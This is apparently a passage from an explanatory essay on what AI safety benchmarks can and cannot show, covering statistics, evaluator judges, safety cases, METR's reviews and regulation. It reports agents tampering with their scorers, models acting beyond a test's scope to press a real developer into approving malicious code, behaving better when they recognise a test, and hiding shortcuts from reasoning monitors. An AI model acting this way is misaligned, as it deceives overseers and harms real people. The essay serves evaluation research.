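A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.05. Ren and colleagues found that good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across the chat models. The correlation fell to 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone. A small change in the metric can therefore turn a test of accuracy into a test of calibration.

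All these figures come from models released by mid-2024. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, even if the models were an independent sample, which they weren't. The models also ranged from tiny to fairly large, so correlations might be lower among the few similar models that a buyer would compare.

Desai and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 53 models and 48 usable benchmarks, using different methods. Model rankings from benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Rankings from benchmarks labelled as testing ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour agreed more closely with those from capability benchmarks than with one another. Separate analyses of models released before and after October 2024 gave similar results.

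One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

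Weak agreement between safety tests doesn't always mean the tests are bad. Doctors rate newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs such as pulse and breathing. The signs needn't rise and fall together for the total to be useful. Safety may likewise be a collection of separate things, in which case one would expect a low correlation between two tests. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks, so some of the links they found may reflect only that ability.

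### Whether capable models are in fact safer

If a safety test ranks models almost exactly as a mathematics exam does, it may provide no information about safety. But more capable models may actually be safer in the respect the test covers, perhaps because they misunderstand fewer instructions and cause fewer accidents. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right, because it would appear in either case.

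Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability, and conclude that safety researchers should spend less time on those, since larger models will probably improve them anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of their paper, advises focusing on problems "that aren't solved with scale". A buyer may still care about the properties that improve with capability. If capable models do cause fewer accidents, that is a good reason to choose one, even if the improvement required no safety research.

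To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary capability and safety training independently, and measure harm outside the test. An invented example shows what they would look for:

| Model (all figures invented) | Test A | Test B | Harmful acts per 1,000 real jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with safety training | 90% | 92% | 2 |
| Large, without | 90% | 61% | 20 |
| Small, with safety training | 60% | 90% | 3 |
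| Small, without | 60% | 58% | 22 |

Test A scores track model size and barely predict harm, while Test B scores predict harm well. If harmful acts had instead fallen from 22 to 2 as model size increased, regardless of training, Test A would have predicted them well. The larger models would then be safer, but Test A would still be redundant because any capability benchmark would give the same prediction.

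No published study comes close to this design with harm in actual use as the outcome, but Wang and colleagues tried a statistical substitute with other tests as the outcomes. They used models' results on two knowledge exams to predict their ranks on AgentHarm and on a separate jailbreak test. They then checked whether models that did better than predicted on AgentHarm also did better than predicted on the jailbreak test. Across 19 models, the correlation was 0.72, so AgentHarm seems to measure something that the knowledge exams don't.

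Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation between them is convergent evidence about that one behaviour, not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general. Because several models came from the same developers, Wang and colleagues also resampled whole developers, which gave a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two other models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would have fallen to 0.46 and the interval would have included zero.

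AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm but had the second-lowest score of the 18 models on a difficult science exam. Some of its apparent safety could therefore be incompetence, and a more capable model just as likely to attempt harmful tasks would be more dangerous.

Correlations found in a small group of models can also vanish when more models are added. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues compared, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at clearing harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

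The same audit offers some evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model safe. Among the more capable models in a larger group of 41, scores for resisting jailbreaks ranged from 45% to 99%. In fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets, these models ranged from almost always doing so to never doing so. Developers' training choices are a plausible cause, but the comparison can't prove it, because knowledge exams don't measure everything a capable agent can do.

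A stronger test would change one thing at a time. A developer could apply the same safety training to models of several sizes, keep untreated copies, and compare benchmark scores with behaviour in a separate trial. Ren and colleagues ask designers of new safety tests to at least report how strongly scores correlate with capability. They add that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have almost no correlation with either capability or safety.

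## What a passed safety test can certify

If a benchmark measures the kind of safety its designers intended and a model completes it without a failure, how much we can conclude about the model's safety depends on how many trials the testers ran, how they chose them, and how closely the trials resemble real use.

### A thousand trials without a failure

Assume that a system fails with the same unknown probability p each time someone uses it, and that testers run n independent trials typical of ordinary use. The chance that every trial goes well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

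(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the rule of three puts its true failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in 10 million uses |
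|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. But 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

The limit is higher if the trials aren't independent. The security company Gray Swan tests whether AI agents cheat on their tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. If an agent always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the repeats would add no information. A perfect score would then be equivalent to passing only 25 independent trials, and the agent might still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios.

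A test can also look clean because the judge missed failures. If the judge catches only a share s of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges of different sizes with a much stronger one. The smallest judge gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the answers that the strongest judge considered serious failures. With that judge, 1,000 apparently clean trials would allow a failure rate of up to 0.54%. The larger judges missed about 10%, which would allow up to 0.33%.

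Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

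Finally, a failure rate doesn't show how bad the failures are. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, typically without a margin of error. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

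### Looking for failures on purpose

Safety testers can reply that they try to break the model instead of sampling requests at random, which finds failures much faster. Suppose a weakness shows up in one ordinary request in a million. Testers who sampled ordinary requests would need about 693,000 for an even chance of seeing it. If an expert suspects that the weakness involves requests in a rare language, and one in 50 such requests triggers it, about 35 attempts give the same chance.

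A clean result against skilled attackers can be more reassuring than the rule of three suggests, which is a good reason to attack a model before release. If every test prompt was harder than anything ordinary users type, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably well below 3/n. But nobody can say how far below without knowing how the attacks compare with ordinary requests.

For the same reason, an attack's success rate isn't the rate at which the model fails in use. The expert's one in 50 applies to requests chosen to cause trouble. The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so testers could report either 1% or 63% for the same model. Ulurmak and Kurban add that the result varies with what the attacker knows and can do, who judges the answers, and which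 defences are switched on.

Yu and colleagues suggest a way to get closer to a rate in use, by weighting each result by how often people make that kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from a safety benchmark, and the shares come from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below gives the results of their formula for those figures.

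| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Unrefused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

Yu and colleagues print 11,500 and 1,200 for the last two rows, which don't follow from their inputs. The refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by 13 points, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. These estimates are rough because they assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. They also give every unrefused request equal weight, although one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many about sex.

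### When use differs from the test

People will ask a released model for things its testers never thought of. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 cover only risks that were already well understood, using fixed triggers such as a list of known jailbreaks. Only two were designed to discover entirely unforeseen behaviour. Once a developer has blocked the jailbreaks on a published list, attackers have reason to try others, so the model may keep a perfect score on the list while new attacks succeed. Only about a third of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

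A pass also applies only to the set-up that was tested. A chatbot that can only write text may pass a test of resistance to fraud, but it may behave differently once it has a web browser and a company credit card.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows how much the set-up matters. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

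AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. The 21% rate (nine in 43) therefore isn't an estimate of how often the models customers use do such things, but it does show what the model could do if the safeguards failed, as they sometimes do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Testing with all the filters working would not show how the product behaves during such a gap.

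### Models that recognise a test

A passed safety test may show only how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. Developers and outside evaluators have found that leading models can often tell a test from real work, and that some behave better when they suspect a test. Their written reasoning sometimes mentions this suspicion. The clues can be as simple as an implausible company name or an overly convenient chance to misbehave.

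A safety test can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. It would misbehave in 2% of the remaining 5%, or one test in a thousand. Testers who ran 1,000 tests would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the rate was below 0.3%. They would then expect fewer than 30,000 failures in 10 million real uses, when there would be 200,000. More tests of the same kind would lower the 0.3% limit without making it more accurate.

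It is hard to establish how much a model's recognising the test contributes to a good result. When Anthropic and AISI examined the Mythos 5 incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 had. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Either would produce the same scores, but only improved training would make the models safer in use.

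A model that believes it is in a simulation may also do things it would avoid if it knew that real people could get hurt. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that behaves badly in an obviously artificial test would do the same in real work, although the break-ins show that an artificial setting doesn't guarantee harmless results.

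Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use, or they can monitor the model after release. Monitoring avoids the problem only if the model's behavior doesn't change in response to signs that it is being monitored.

### Training against the measure

A developer can also spoil a safety measure by rewarding a model for doing well on it. Adaptive overfitting can happen even when people only use scores to choose between models, but training changes the model itself, which may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

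Google found an example by accident. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly, also applied to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

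Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves rose by the same proportion, from 100 to 126, the number taken silently would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

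In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the original run. Google used a small training run that was not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply to its products. The company gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

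Developers publish results on tests of whether models behave as intended, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard for outsiders to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. A developer could help by keeping some tests entirely out of training and saying which ones they were. It would also have to avoid using results on those tests to choose training methods.

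### What safety benchmarks do well

These problems don't make a failure less informative. Even a thousand good transcripts can't prove that a model would never help plan a fraud, but one transcript in which it does help proves that this can happen and gives engineers something to fix.

Benchmarks are also good at catching regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into a working system. Suppose the old version of a model had no failures in 1,000 trials and the new version has 12 on the same trials. If the two versions were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either, and the chance of all 12 occurring in the new one would be about one in 4,000. The developer should investigate before releasing the new version, even if nobody knows how often either version would fail in use.

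The same logic applies to comparisons between companies' models if all the models are tested under the same protocol. On Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even with only 25 scenarios, chance can't plausibly explain that difference. A buyer who wants an agent that cheats less has a good reason to try GPT-6.2 Astra first, though neither figure predicts how often the models would cheat on the buyer's own tasks.

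Gautam and colleagues built a tool for this kind of comparison, for organisations such as a Norwegian public agency that has no safety benchmark in its own language. One AI model simulates the user, the model under test responds, and a third model, the judge, grades each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. To check that the tool detects a real difference in safety, the researchers compared ordinary models with copies altered so that they would not refuse requests. When the larger models served as judge and simulated user, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of its altered copy at least 89% of the time.

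Scores still varied between repeated runs. For ordinary models, one run's score typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100. The average of any nine of those runs will be close to the average of all ten because they share nine runs, so the 0.9-point gap that Gautam and colleagues cite is not good evidence that ten runs are enough. A typical gap of 8.3 points for a single run implies a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for a ten-run average, and so a margin of error of about ±10 points on the difference between two models. Ten runs are therefore enough to confirm the larger of the 5-to-20-point differences they report, but not the smaller ones.

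They also report critical failures separately, because seven perfect grades and one critical failure give the same average as four perfect grades and four grades of 3.

According to Gautam and colleagues, an agency may conclude from their scores that one model did better than another on these scenarios, with this judge and these settings. The scores do not establish that the better model is safe, that the test covered every hazard, or that either model is ready for use. Changing any part of the set-up creates a new test, so the agency must then run both models again.

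### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways write a safety case to decide whether a system is ready for use. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The engineers define "safe enough", break the claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each.

Take an invented shop that wants an AI agent to handle refunds. It will accept a wrongful refund of more than $100 in at most one conversation in 100,000. Its safety case might make four claims:

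1. The agent wrongly proposes such a refund in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. In a test of 30,000 simulated conversations, it never did so.
2. The payment system sends every refund above $100 to a member of staff, who rejects at least nine in ten of the wrongful ones.
3. The shop uses the same model, instructions and tools as in the test, and repeats the test after every change.
4. Real customers, including dishonest ones, behave like the simulated ones.

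If all four claims hold, the rate is below 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. The benchmark result supports only the first claim, and the agent alone wouldn't have met the shop's target. Writing out the argument also shows where it is weak. Staff may reject nine in ten ordinary mistakes but hardly any forged receipts, which are also most likely to have fooled the agent.

The developer of an advanced AI model can argue that the model is unable to cause a certain harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Test results support each argument differently. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, presents tests to support the argument that a model is unable to scheme. Scheming means knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal that the developer doesn't share. The tests measure whether a model can work out facts about its own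 situation and get around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails them very likely couldn't scheme successfully once deployed. A low score is therefore reassuring, as long as the model was really trying.

Anthropic published an early attempt at such an argument in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer case. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that the developer didn't intend, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has thought of the relevant threats.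 Its assessment of the models' behaviour supports one of the four parts of the claim about severe misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's August Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

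They found the argument much weaker than its conclusion, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and they say the company's feedback didn't change their conclusions. With more access, they might have found better evidence or more problems.

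A test can support a claim that a model lacks an ability only while models still fail it, so safety arguments based on a model's limits weaken as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The tasks were too easy to set a limit, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

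METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research had been low in July, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### What laws and company policies ask for

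Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that companies cite safety scores in the documents they publish with new models, auditors use them to advise on deployment, and regulatory frameworks increasingly include them in risk assessments.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, document attempts to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can help show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, which commits them to defining acceptable risk in advance and leaving a safety margin. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of outside evaluators' role. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management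 framework is voluntary. None of these sets a benchmark score that certifies a model as safe. They treat testing as one part of managing risk, much as a safety case does.

Some company policies tie test scores more directly to decisions about safeguards. Google built its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model's abilities could pose a severe risk without further precautions. Anthropic's policy also uses capability thresholds. A developer should add safeguards or study the model more closely if it scores near a threshold, and can continue without doing so if it scores well below.

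On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer has a reason to prefer a low score, the opposite of the usual incentive on a leaderboard. A dangerous model will look harmless if it is tested half-heartedly or deliberately underperforms. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore has sections on how testers drew out the model's full abilities, on testing by outsiders and, for chemical and biological risks, on whether the model recognised tests or held back.
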